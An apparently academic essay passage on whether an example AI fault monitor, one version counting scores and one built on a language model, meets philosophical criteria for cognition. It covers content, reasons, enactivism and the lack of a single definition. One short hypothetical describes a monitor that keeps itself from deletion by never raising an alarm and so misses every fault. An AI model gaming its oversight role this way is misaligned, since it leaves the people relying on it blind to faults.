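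This is a good argument that some content is not derived, but it doesn't identify which systems have such content. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of what gives a state its content. Their condition easily excludes notebooks, but without such a theory it can't settle harder cases.

Adams and Aizawa also require cognition to involve the right kind of causal process. A chess computer that examines millions of positions is not doing what a grandmaster does when she considers a few, even if both find the same move. They can't yet specify the right kind of process, and they concede in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

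### Whether computation needs an observer

Searle, who ridiculed McCarthy's claim about thermostats, went further in 1990 and argued that computation itself exists only relative to an observer. He thought computation was like money, which is money only because people treat it that way, and unlike mass, which a mountain has whatever anyone thinks. Physicists can find voltages in a chip but no zeros and ones, because people decide which voltages count as which. He argued that with enough freedom to decide, someone could find a pattern in the moving molecules of a wall that matched the steps of a word processor. If he is right, even the counting done by the counting version exists only from the point of view of its users.

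The wall is a weak example because it is easy to match a pattern to something that has already happened. A word processor would have done something different if its user had pressed another key, whereas the wall doesn't depend on inputs in this way. The monitor is like the word processor in this respect, since more false alarms would have raised its threshold. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude walls, but he insisted that people would still be assigning the zeros and ones.

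That is true, but it does little to weaken functionalism, because the tally would raise the threshold whatever anyone called the voltages. Searle's argument does not affect the monitor's causal organisation. It casts doubt only on what the monitor's symbols mean, as Adams and Aizawa's condition already did.

### Acting for reasons

In *The Mark of the Cognitive*, Adams and Garrison (2013) tie cognition to actions that a system performs for reasons. For example, a cat creeps towards a bird because it wants food and believes the bird is edible. The cat represents both its goal and the means of achieving it. The reasons must also belong to the individual. There may be an evolutionary reason why plants turn their leaves towards the light, but a particular plant does so because of its chemistry and has no reason of its own.

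The condition excludes some impressive behaviour. Bacteria swim towards food and away from toxins. Slime mould can find the shortest route through a maze to food, and can time its movements to fit regular bursts of cold. Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory, went around collecting drinks cans, but Adams and Garrison say that such robots have no concept of a can. Chemistry or electronics can explain what these systems do, but physics might explain everything a person does too. Adams and Garrison exclude the systems because a person's behaviour, unlike theirs, also has an explanation in terms of what her inner states represent.

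Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, objects that Adams and Garrison assume what they need to prove. Their examples support the condition only if bacteria and robots are not cognitive, and their only argument for that is the condition itself. They can't appeal to common sense, because people disagree about these cases. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, argue from experimental evidence that plants behave like animals in many ways and are literally cognitive agents.

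Elpidorou also argues that the condition excludes too much. A patient known as DF can't tell by sight whether lines are horizontal or vertical, because carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the part of her visual system that recognises shapes. Yet when researchers asked her to put a card through a slot set at various angles, she turned the card correctly. Her desire to post the card and her belief that there was a slot explain why she tried, but not why she succeeded, because she had no belief about the angle. Elpidorou considers her success cognitive anyway, partly because she could choose whether to act and could learn from her mistakes.

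Adams and Garrison defended their account in a short reply, also called *The Mark of the Cognitive* (2014). One possible defence is to apply the condition to whole systems instead of single processes. DF would then still count as a cognitive system, because she acts for reasons in the rest of her life. The monitor would not, because it has no wider life in which to have reasons. But this defence leaves Elpidorou's first objection unanswered, so anyone who already thinks the monitor is cognitive can reject the condition.

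### Whose process it is

Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, offers four conditions that are together enough to make a process cognitive. First, the process handles information. Second, its proper function, the function its history gives it, is to make new information available. Third, it does this by producing a representational state in a subject, and Rowlands assumes that this state has non-derived content. Fourth, the process belongs to that subject.

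The first three conditions come from how cognitive scientists work. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, the brain turns the pattern of light on the retina into a rough sketch of edges and textures, and then into fuller descriptions of the scene. Each stage adds information that can be wrong, because it is in effect a guess about what caused the pattern of light.

Rowlands added the fourth condition because of telescopes. A telescope turns one image into another, its function is to reveal things such as Saturn's rings, and it helps produce a perception in the person looking through it. It therefore meets the first three conditions. Yet hardly anyone would say that cognition happens inside a telescope, which Rowlands explains by saying that the process inside it belongs to nobody.

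A process can belong to someone even if it happens outside their body. If surgeons routed a man's gut through an external device that added missing enzymes, the digestion would still be his, because it would break down his food and supply his body with energy. Rowlands thinks a cognitive process similarly belongs to a subject by being integrated into the subject's psychological life. He suspects this ultimately means conscious life.

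The example monitor looks much like a telescope pointed at the watched system. It provides information, but the engineer is the one who receives it. Rowlands claims only that his four conditions are sufficient, so a process that fails one may still be cognitive. But he holds that every cognitive process needs an owner, and the monitor has no obvious psychological life for its processes to belong to.

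Someone might go further and require a first-person perspective, a point of view from which the thinking takes place. *The mark of the cognitive*, Pisano's doctoral thesis, makes a case for this requirement and then rejects it. Some of Pisano's reasons also count against starting from human cognition and asking what resembles it. Pisano prefers to start from biology but doesn't expect this to settle every dispute. If Pisano is right, the monitor's lack of a point of view does not show that it isn't cognitive.

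### How a state could mean something by itself

If some content is not derived, it must come from something other than an interpreter. An obvious candidate is information. Rowlands describes two standards for when a signal carries information about something. The strict standard requires the signal to make that thing certain, while the looser one requires only that the signal make it more likely.

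The example monitor's alarms fail the strict standard but easily meet the looser one. At the monitor's original threshold, the probability of a fault was 15% for a step with an alarm (9 of 59) and 0.1% for a step without one (1 of 941).

Information isn't enough for meaning, though, because an alarm may also be evidence of other things, such as a hard task or a long step. Something has to make the alarm about faults in particular. Otherwise, the 50 alarms on sound steps would not be false, and a state must be capable of being wrong to represent anything.

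Fred Dretske's solution, developed in the 1980s, relies on learning. Suppose a jay falls ill after eating a monarch butterfly and avoids monarchs from then on. Some state in its brain already tended to occur when it saw a monarch. Learning gave that state control over the bird's behaviour because it indicated monarchs, and so indicating monarchs became its function. If a scrap of orange paper later triggers the same state, the state is mistaken, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. A car's fuel gauge can also be wrong, but only because people gave it the function of indicating fuel.

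Ruth Millikan, writing in the same period, gave a broader account of functions, in which a thing's function is what earlier versions of it did that led to more copies. A thing can have such a function even if it usually fails to perform it. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function. In Nicholas Shea's 2018 version, evolution, learning and an organism's own survival can all determine functions. For Shea, the content of a state depends on the relation to the world that helps explain how the system performs its task.

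These theories face two well-known problems. First, a history of learning may not settle what a state is about. The jay's state might represent monarchs, or bad food, or anything orange and black, since all three went together while it was learning. Second, the theories seem to give history too much weight. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, his exact double. The double would talk just as he did, but on a strictly historical theory its words and thoughts would mean nothing at first.

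The same would be true of two monitors with identical settings if one had learned them and the other had acquired them by chance. A functionalist would treat the two alike, but a historical theory implies that only the first has states with content, even though no test of their present behaviour could tell them apart.

### Whether training gives a network content

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. A language model trained on text appears to be in the same position, since its training data contains only words alongside other words.

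The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that a language model can escape this problem. It draws two conditions from historical theories of content. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process, which can be training, must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Text can provide the information because people write about the world. This link to the world is indirect, but so is most people's link to quarks and ancient cities. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the clearest case of selection is fine-tuning, further training meant to make a model more helpful and accurate. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on how the world is. They are less confident about training on text prediction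 alone, but they cite networks that learned only to predict moves in a board game and developed internal states that tracked the position on the board and affected their predictions.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that any such tracking is parasitic on human experience. They compare what a person in situation *h* could conclude from reliable texts with what the same person would take a model's output to mean. The output is sound when

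P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

so that every claim the user finds in it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from the texts. People can also compare texts with experience, but the model has no such route to the world, and its users supply the meaning of its output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the problem of grounding, of connecting words to the world, without solving it.

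Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to the appeal to selection. Historical theories became credible by explaining animals without language, which natural selection shaped through activities such as feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects language models for producing adequate language, so they derive their connection to the world from human raters. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words need a speaker's intentions to have a definite meaning, and that language models lack the attitudes this requires. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is more sympathetic, holding that if models are grounded at all, it is because training turns the traces that people's references leave in language into stable numerical relations.

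Content can depend on other people without being derived. A child who has never seen a whale may learn about whales from picture books and her parents' corrections, but her beliefs about them are still her own. Teaching differs from labelling because its results don't depend on the teacher's later decisions. The meaning of the log changes as soon as the engineer decides that 0 will now mean "fault", but a trained network stays the same until someone retrains it, even if the raters change their minds about what counts as a good answer. So the content, if there is any, belongs to the trained system, even though the trainers did much to determine it.

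Rowlands would accept that non-derived content can have a history, but not that it can come from other content. Raters' judgements have content, so a strict reading of his rule might disqualify a network that learned from them, but it might also disqualify the child. Developers also train models without relying on raters' opinions, using tasks with automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. A person still chooses the check, but the result depends on what the program does, so Cojocariu's objection is weaker there.

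Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, raised a harder problem. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide them to success, and people judge that success just as they judge a language model's. If fine-tuning gives a language model content, perhaps tuning gives a controller content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this without crediting the controller with a mind, because they deny that content is enough for a mind or for understanding. But non-derived content would then be too common to separate cognitive systems from many ordinary machines.

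### Applying the conditions to the monitor

The counting version has a better claim to content than it appears to from its log. If an engineer chose the weights behind its score by hand, the score means "fault" only because she intended it to. But if the monitor learned its weights, as probes usually do, it computes the score the way it does because doing so tracked faults in training, which is the kind of history that Dretske and Shea look for.

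The monitor's connection to the system it watches is also unusually direct. Floridi and colleagues object that language models work from people's descriptions of the world, but the monitor reads activations, which are part of the watched system's processing rather than descriptions of it. They might reply that the monitor still receives only data and has no experience. But if experience is required, even a perfect causal connection would not be enough.

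| Condition | Counting version | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-derived content | The log fails, but a learned score may pass | Depends on whether training gives language models content |
| The right kind of process | Probably fails, since it only tallies and averages | Unclear until someone specifies the right kind |
| Reasons of its own | Fails, since it follows a rule that someone else wrote | Depends on whether its written reasons are really its own |
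| Belonging to a subject | Fails, since it has no psychological life | Fails if the subject must be conscious, and is otherwise open |

Whether the language-model version counts as cognitive on this view depends mostly on the wider dispute about language models, but some difficulties are specific to the monitor. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that a model's weights stay fixed once developers deploy it, although the product around it may store new information. The outcomes that arrive at stage 3 therefore change the log and the threshold but not the network. Any content in the network's states comes from earlier training, probably on other tasks, while the monitor stores what it learns from this job in a text file. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the model, to another component or to the whole system, and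 they leave the question open.

Even if the network's states have content, it may not be what the written reasons suggest. The monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested wrote about faulty reasoning while responding partly to whether answers matched. Bad reasoning and wrong answers would often have occurred together in training, as monarchs and orange-and-black patterns did for the jay. A state that the monitor reports as "this step is faulty" might therefore represent "this will not lead to the expected answer". Researchers would have to separate the two, for instance by using flawed arguments that reach the right answer, and see whether the state follows the reasoning or the answer.

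Reasons are even harder to establish. The language-model version might write that it should raise its threshold because too many of its alarms are false. This gives a goal and a means, as Adams and Garrison require. That an engineer chose the goal does not by itself disqualify it, since an employee whose manager sets the same 2% target can make it her own because she wants to keep her job or do it well. But the monitor would also need wants of some kind, and Lin warns against treating a model's fluent writing as evidence that it has any.

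## The view that only self-maintaining systems are cognitive

Living things have wants because they have needs. A bacterium dies if it finds no food, so sugar is good for it whether or not anyone thinks so. Some biologists and philosophers conclude that only a system that must keep itself in existence can be cognitive. In their view, the monitor is not cognitive because nothing is at stake for it, however well it works and whatever its states mean.

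### How living things come to have something at stake

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", to name what they thought distinguishes life. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts that produce it. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than the parts of the factory.

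Maturana and Varela thought that any such system was already cognitive. According to Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006) in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, the two held this view because living things respond appropriately to changing surroundings and preserve their own organisation while doing so. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, quotes Maturana and Varela's conclusion that "living as a process is a process of cognition".

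But a cell either keeps producing itself or dies, and nothing in the definition of self-production makes one way of being alive better than another. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo filled this gap by adding adaptivity, the ability to detect whether conditions are getting better or worse and to act before they become fatal. He and Evan Thompson are leading defenders of enactivism, the view that cognition is a living thing's active engagement with its surroundings, not the construction of an inner picture of them.

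Enactivists start from the fact that an organism's parts are always breaking down, so it exists only as long as it keeps replacing them. The conditions it must maintain to do this make up its viability, and they give it a standard by which events are good or bad for it. Sugar is only a molecule, but it is food for a bacterium that would die without it, and more of it is better than less. A stone has no such standard, because it doesn't have to do anything to remain a stone. Enactivists say that an organism that regulates itself by such a standard is making sense of its world, and that this is the simplest form of cognition.

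### A standard that someone else chose

The monitor at stage 5 also applies a standard, and by the account of Rosenblueth and colleagues it has a purpose. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (Šekrst, 2026) describes Barandiaran and Moreno's objection that this account reduces purpose to outward behaviour and feedback, whereas genuine purpose depends on norms that arise within the system. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) similarly contrasts a thermostat, whose function comes from its users or designers, with a part of an organism, which has a function because it helps to maintain the organism that in turn maintains it.

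If the monitor's false-alarm rate rose to 8%, the people who answer its alarms would waste time and the engineer would hear about it. Its evaluation would correctly record a failure, but the failure would be bad only for people, since the monitor would keep running as before.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can assess its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the system itself. A classifier that learns from labelled examples does not assess itself, because checking its answers requires labels that someone else supplies. A control system continually measures its distance from a target. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, can also assess an action by its later consequences. But designers choose both the target and the rewards.

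The monitor at stage 5 is a control system in this sense, but it depends on outcomes supplied from outside to identify its false alarms. Rafiee and Sutton think language models can't evaluate their outputs without such help either. This is probably too strong, since the language model in Sun and colleagues' search agent judged steps usefully without knowing the right answers. But its memory came from searches with known results, so the standard of success still came from outside. Both versions of the example monitor also get their standard of success from outside. The language-model version can explain at length why a false alarm is regrettable, but a false alarm harms it no more than it harms the counting version.

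### What cognition requires beyond life

Some researchers who look for the roots of cognition in biology deny that all life is cognitive. Van Duijn and colleagues object that if "cognitive" just means "alive", the word is redundant and can't be used to distinguish a rabbit's abilities from a carrot's. They also require sensorimotor coordination, which means that an organism uses what it senses to guide its movements, and its movements change what it senses next.

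The bacterium *E. coli* meets this requirement. It swims in a fairly straight run, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off in a new direction. It is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends, so it compares the current amount with the amount in the recent past. When food is increasing, it tumbles less often, which gradually carries it towards the source. Thousands of receptors feed a signalling system that has one pathway for perception and another for adaptation, and that also serves as a short memory.

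Moreno and his collaborators argued that cognition requires a nervous system, because only nerves can control movement independently enough of metabolism. Van Duijn and colleagues reply that a bacterium's signalling system already does this, since it has its own organisation even though metabolism powers it.

*E. coli* and some oil droplets made by chemists both follow chemical gradients, but only the bacterium's swimming helps keep it alive. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* defines cognition as sensorimotor coupling that serves a system's existential needs, and concludes that the droplets don't show it. The example monitor is even further from meeting this definition, because it doesn't maintain itself and its alarms don't change what it reads next. If an alarm automatically halted the watched system, the monitor would gain something like sensorimotor coupling, but it would still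 have no needs for the coupling to serve.

Pamela Lyon's 2006 biogenic approach is looser because it is a way of studying cognition, not a definition of it. Sims contrasts it with an "anthropogenic" approach, which starts from human abilities such as reasoning and looks for them in other species. Lyon starts from what cognition does for living things and works up from the simplest organisms. In a passage that Sims quotes, she calls cognition a biological function but adds "whatever it may be in the future". This allows for cognitive machines, but it gives no reason to count the example monitor as cognitive.

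Šekrst proposes four criteria that together mark the lower limit of cognition, and argues that fungi meet all of them.

| Criterion | Fungi | Example monitor at stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses feedback to regulate its behaviour | Change how they grow when food runs short | Raises its threshold when too many alarms are false |
| Maintains the internal conditions it needs to survive | Keep water pressure and the flow of nutrients within limits | Has no such conditions to maintain |
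| Behaves differently because of past encounters | Grow better in severe heat after mild heat | Sets its threshold from its log |
| Changes over different time scales in ways that prepare it for the future | Produce spores that carry molecules suited to the conditions in which they formed | Forecasts the next score but makes no use of the forecast |

The evidence for memory in fungi is uneven. In one experiment, 19 species of soil fungus received a mild heat shock at 35 °C and later a stronger one at 40 °C. Eight of them grew better under the stronger shock than fungi that had not received the mild one. In another, researchers let a fungus spread from a block of wood to a new piece of wood, then moved the original block to fresh soil. The fungus regrew mostly from the side that had faced the new wood. Šekrst admits that this side may have carried more fungus, and that she knows of no independent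 replication. She answers the first concern by arguing that memory in a fungus consists of a lasting physical bias towards past food.

She doesn't count every physical trace as a memory. A bent branch records the force that bent it, but the record doesn't help keep the tree alive. So even her account of memory depends mostly on the requirement to maintain viability, and a strict reader could deny that the monitor's log is a memory.

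A monitor doesn't meet this requirement just by keeping its false-alarm rate within limits. W. Ross Ashby, co-author of the good regulator theorem, used the term "essential variables" for quantities that a system must keep within limits, such as an animal's temperature, and he didn't restrict the idea to living things. An engineer could therefore call the false-alarm rate an essential variable. But an animal dies if its temperature strays too far, whereas the monitor keeps running at any false-alarm rate.

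### Imagining alternatives or preparing for trouble

Theorists who agree about how living things regulate themselves can still disagree about where cognition begins. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a living thing survives by staying within a small range of states. It must therefore avoid sensory states that would be surprising for its kind, as being on dry land is for a fish. It can't calculate surprise directly, so it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise. It does this both by revising its model of the world and by acting to make its expectations come true.

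*From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) uses this framework to describe three imaginary creatures. The simplest resembles a bacterium that expects food and tumbles whenever it finds less than before. It can't tell a real shortage from a brief dip. A more capable creature has an internal clock. If its surroundings thicken in the cold each night, so that swimming takes more energy, it can learn the pattern and slow down before dusk.

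The most advanced creature can work out what would happen under conditions that may not hold. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of food, so tumbling off in a random direction is riskier on a bright day. This creature can simulate a bright world and a dull one, judge which is more like the actual world, and choose accordingly. It can also act just to find out which world it is in. Corcoran and colleagues count a creature as cognitive only if it can reason about counterfactual situations like these. They would accept the bacterium *E. coli* as a cognitive agent if experiments showed that it seeks out information to plan its next moves.

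In 2021 Sims and Julian Kiverstein replied that this is too strict. They require only allostasis, self-regulation in which an organism acts before a disturbance arrives. In a 2008 experiment, Tagkopoulos and colleagues warmed *E. coli* from 25 °C to 37 °C, as happens when a mammal swallows it. The bacteria began to shut down the chemistry that uses oxygen while oxygen was still plentiful, apparently because warmth comes before the loss of oxygen in a gut. When the researchers bred bacteria in conditions where extra oxygen followed warmth, the response faded. The bacteria were preparing for a change that their ancestors had repeatedly met, and nothing suggests that they imagined alternatives.

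The example monitor reverses the order of difficulty. To forecast the next score at stage 4, the counting version only averages recent scores and compares no alternatives. But the language-model version could write that the next score will probably stay low if the watched system rereads a file and jump if it guesses at the contents. If it then used this comparison to decide what to look for, it might meet Corcoran and colleagues' condition. Even the counting version does something similar at stage 5, when it recounts its log to find how many false alarms a higher threshold would have raised. Corcoran and colleagues were writing about living things, but their condition doesn't mention survival.

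Kiverstein and Sims would not call the monitor cognitive for making such forecasts, however accurate, because it anticipates trouble in the watched system and has no condition of its own to protect. It therefore fails their test, though it might pass the one that requires counterfactual reasoning. Bacteria pass Kiverstein and Sims's test but probably fail the counterfactual one.

Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, doubts that much depends on the dispute. Neither side denies that the abilities the other describes exist, and reserving the word "cognition" for one of them does not further explain how that ability arose from life.

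### Too many organisms and too few machines

Fred Adams, who with Aizawa made non-derived content a condition of cognition, objected in 2018 that biogenic researchers are studying something other than cognition. He thinks cognition involves concepts, which distinguish things more finely than the senses do. A person who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing the air molecules moving faster on average, since these are the same event. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. Adams sees no sign of conceptual thought in bacteria or plants, so he describes their behaviour as a built-in response to information.

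Adams appeals to what cognitive scientists study, and Sims replies that they also study much that falls outside Adams's definition. A baseball fielder, for instance, can catch a high ball by running so that it keeps a steady position in his field of view, which doesn't require him to form concepts of its path. If Adams answered that such research isn't about cognition, he would be using his definition to select the evidence for it. Sims's reply is convincing, but it shows only that the practice of cognitive science doesn't support Adams's boundary, not that a better boundary would include bacteria.

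Sims therefore offers his own account of how a state can be about something, in which this is a matter of degree. The further ahead a state lets an organism prepare, the more complex the state's content. States with the simplest content direct an organism towards or away from conditions that affect its survival. Sims adds that even if every organism is cognitive, not everything an organism does is cognition, which answers part of the worry that the view counts too many things as cognitive.

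Another objection, that the view excludes machines by definition and so rules out the monitor in advance, holds only for versions that require life itself. It doesn't hold for versions that require self-maintenance, because self-maintenance may not depend on chemistry. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules, a "glider" is a small pattern that moves across the grid. Each arrangement of its squares produces the next, and a collision can destroy it. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) uses a glider as a toy model of precariousness, the enactivists' term for living things' constant risk of ceasing to exist, and illustrates three kinds of fragility, which it calls systemic, processual and thermodynamic. A glider lacks adaptivity, because it does nothing to avoid a collision. But if a pattern in software can be fragile in the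 relevant ways, the view doesn't exclude machines as such.

Enactivists have a harder time explaining why a system with no needs couldn't think. A program that identifies a rare disease from a scan gains nothing by being right, yet it isn't obvious that this prevents it from reasoning about the scan. One answer, which Rafiee and Sutton draw from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that any two situations resemble each other in countless ways, and an organism's needs determine which resemblances matter. But training can do this too. A probe trained to detect faults responds to the resemblances that were useful for that task, although it has no needs. The argument from needs is therefore a good reason to deny that the monitor has standards of its own, but a weaker reason to deny that it is cognitive.

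### What a monitor would need to qualify

Rafiee and Sutton say that artificial systems don't yet have standards of their own in the enactivists' sense. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which they both regard as closer to enactivism than most of AI. They describe programs that reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, and others that construct new goals from experience. These programs depend less on goals that a designer fixed in advance, but a designer still decided to reward learning progress, for example.

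Rafiee and Sutton leave open what an artificial system would have to maintain, but suggest its battery, hardware or learned competence. For a monitor, the most natural candidate is competence, because updates to the model it watches can erode that competence. A monitor could detect early signs of this, gather new cases and retrain itself before its alarms became unreliable. It would then be acting in advance to preserve its own competence, much as Kiverstein and Sims require.

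A monitor that has become useless keeps running until someone switches it off, whereas a bacterium that can no longer find food starves. López-Díaz and Gershenson set an even stricter standard. They define an autonomous system as one that itself regenerates the constraints that make it what it is, which in a cell include enzymes and membranes. The system may take energy and materials from outside, as every organism does. A monitor's dependence on mains electricity therefore wouldn't count against it, but its dependence on people to supply and repair its code and hardware would.

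Suppose a company deleted any monitor whose false-alarm rate stayed above 2%. The monitor's existence would then depend on its performance, so on a looser version of the view it might have something at stake. On a stricter version it would not, because it would still play no part in producing itself and the threat would exist only because of a company rule. But the threat's coming from people can't be decisive, because a farmer may get rid of a sheepdog that won't work, and the dog's needs are still its own. The dog differs from the monitor in having a body that it must keep alive whether or not the farmer keeps it.

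The rule would also be a bad way to run a monitor. A monitor that adjusted itself only to survive would avoid false alarms by setting its threshold at 1, so it would never raise an alarm and would miss every fault.

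## The view that cognition has no single definition

Anyone can list everything the counting version of the example monitor does, yet functionalists, enactivists and philosophers who think cognition requires reasons can still disagree about whether it is cognitive. No discovery about the monitor could settle the disagreement, because they already agree on what it does. Some philosophers suspect that "cognition" has no single correct definition, at least at present.

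### Three jobs for one definition

Facchin starts from the three purposes that a mark of the cognitive should serve: identifying cognitive systems, showing which research traditions to pursue, and settling which disciplines belong to cognitive science. The last affects where money and effort go. If microbiology is part of cognitive science, for instance, somebody has to pay for microbiologists and psychologists to share their methods and results.

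Changes in the field have made these jobs more pressing. Early AI researchers worked on games such as draughts, and regarded computers as thinkers that couldn't yet see or move properly. Many cognitive scientists now start from perception and movement instead. Few things are cognitive if playing draughts is a central case of cognition, but plants, bacteria and simple robots may count if steering by what one senses is a central case.

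All three jobs call for a technical sense of "cognition", just as physicists use "energy" in a technical sense that has little to do with the everyday one. But Facchin finds that philosophers often defend their proposed marks of cognition by appealing to intuition. Adams and Garrison, for example, say that a cognitive system must have reasons of its own, although Facchin thinks no research tradition in cognitive science mentions such reasons. Intuition also has a poor record of identifying scientific categories. It led people to treat two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as one stone called jade.

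Everyday intuition probably can't supply a definition of cognition, because people's intuitions differ. In one survey, 44% of Swiss respondents thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they were not. Even a shared notion would probably lack necessary conditions, since on two leading psychological theories people sort things by overall similarity to typical or remembered examples. And a definition that captured the everyday notion perfectly would still be a poor guide to research. Vision, for example, is probably at least two processes, though people think of it as one. That would explain how the patient DF could post a card through a slot whose angle she couldn't see.

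Cognitive science is the other possible source of a mark. Its research traditions have treated cognition as the manipulation of symbols, as activity in networks of simple units, as the changing state of a whole system of brain, body and surroundings, and as prediction. These views imply different marks, some of which contradict one another. For example, some researchers hold that cognition is in an important sense independent of the environment, while enactivists hold that it essentially depends on the environment. The marks therefore can't all be true. Joining them with "or" would avoid the contradiction, but the resulting definition would cover whatever any tradition studies and so make no progress on what cognition is.

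Someone therefore has to choose a definition, and Facchin argues that there is no neutral way to do so. Researchers can't settle the choice with evidence, because the traditions dispute what counts as evidence about cognition. Where one researcher finds a representation in the brain, another finds only a link in a causal chain. Researchers haven't settled it by argument either. Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's attack on early neural networks were unusually persuasive, yet both traditions survived, and neural networks went on to dominate AI. Even if one tradition won, its members might not agree on a single mark of cognition. Corcoran and colleagues, for example, share a framework with Kiverstein and Sims but draw the line between cognitive and non-cognitive systems in a different place.

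The traditions might still merge, or one might win, so Facchin claims only that nobody can supply a mark while cognitive science remains this divided. He adds that people who want a mark can't comfortably wait for the divisions to end. They want one because they fear that the science will go wrong without it, and they lose that reason if they trust the science to resolve its divisions on its own.

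Facchin also leaves open whether cognition has a sharp boundary that nobody has found or only a blurred one. If the boundary is sharp, the monitor either is or isn't cognitive, and people don't know which. If it is blurred, the monitor may be neither definitely cognitive nor definitely not, and there may be nothing more to find out.

This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have the mark today, but it sets a high standard for success. Behaviourism survived Chomsky's attack but lost its dominance in psychology. A mark that similarly won over most researchers, but not all, might do its three jobs well enough. Facchin also treats the traditions as equally worth pursuing because none is obviously false and each makes progress by its own standards. This is a good reason to fund them all, but a weaker reason to think they are equally right about cognition.

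### Working without a mark

The philosopher Colin Allen argued in 2017 that cognitive scientists needn't be embarrassed about lacking a single definition of cognition. Biology has flourished without a definition of life, and biologists study viruses in the same way whether or not they count them as alive. Specialists in marine mammals study both porpoises and polar bears, which are not close relatives, without searching for a feature that defines marine mammals. Allen regards "cognition" as a similar umbrella term. Scientists mostly model and test particular abilities such as memory, learning and decision-making.

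This view still limits what people can call cognitive, because Allen expects researchers to show that models of familiar cases also fit unfamiliar ones. For example, when a swarm of honeybees chooses a new nest site, bees that favour one site inhibit those that favour another. Competing groups of neurons inhibit each other in much the same way, and similar models describe both. For the example monitor, a researcher might ask whether its threshold shifts after feedback the way people become more cautious after false alarms. People could still disagree about what counts as memory or decision-making, but Allen thinks that would be progress, because scientists have tested models of those abilities.

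Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, agrees that much research can proceed without a definition of cognition but thinks the comparison with biology is misleading. Biologists would keep studying viruses even if a definition of life excluded them, whereas philosophers use definitions of cognition to argue about what cognitive scientists should study. The outcome of these arguments could affect which projects receive public money.

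Akagi's remedy is an account of cognition that describes where experts disagree instead of taking sides. Akagi argues that the scientific concept of cognition is changing for the better, and that such an account could record this progress. Facchin describes a later proposal of Akagi's that has a variable for each point of dispute, whose possible values are the positions people actually hold. Applied to the monitor, this would give conditional answers, such as that the monitor is cognitive if the five functions are enough, but not if the standard of success must be the system's own. A funding body could use these answers to understand why its advisers disagree, but not to decide whose advice to take.

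In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner still hopes to decide whether particular cases count as cognition. He uses philosopher Richard Boyd's idea of a natural category whose members need not share an essence. Instead, they share many properties from a cluster that tends to occur together because at least one common mechanism produces it. Chimpanzees probably form such a category, and so do earthquakes, but the things in the boot of someone's car do not.

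Buckner takes his cluster from psychologists who study animals, because they regularly have to decide whether an animal has worked something out or merely learned an association. The cluster contains eight kinds of flexibility. A cognitive process needn't show all eight, but showing only one or two isn't enough.

An experiment on cause and effect illustrates why. An animal learns that a light and a tone together lead to food, and then that the light alone leads to food. If it now responds less to the tone, it seems to have worked out that the light was the real cause. Psychologists once thought no associative model could explain this effect, but later ones did. Buckner replies that no single test was ever decisive, and that the mechanism that passes this one must also be able to pass the others. If it can, the associative model may be describing a cognitive process in finer detail rather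 than showing that the process isn't cognitive.

Buckner's theory gives a new reason to treat the two versions of the monitor differently. In the counting version, the five functions have no common source. An engineer added them one at a time, and she could delete the forecast without affecting the tally. In the language-model version, one network does most of the processing, so damage to it would probably impair several functions at once. This is closer to what Buckner requires, although the mechanisms he considers are in brains.

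Allen doubts that such clusters reveal much. Radios, electronic fuel injection and adjustable wing mirrors also occur together in cars and share an electrical system, but they don't form a deep natural category. The monitor's functions might likewise share a network without forming one. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the network uses the same internal states for several functions or merely runs them all on the same hardware.

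Facchin accepts that Buckner's theory avoids many of his objections. But he argues that a cluster of properties has borderline cases, so it can't do the three jobs he set out. He regards the search for such a cluster as a different and possibly valuable project.

### Whether doing without a mark makes cognition too easy to find

Adams and Aizawa think it is dangerous to give up on a mark of the cognitive. They argue that without one, researchers can identify cognition only by comparison with familiar examples, and will attribute it to too many systems because processes that aren't cognitive can produce the same results. They also fear a return to behaviourism. The monitor would be easy to misjudge, since it might flag exactly the same steps as a careful human reviewer.

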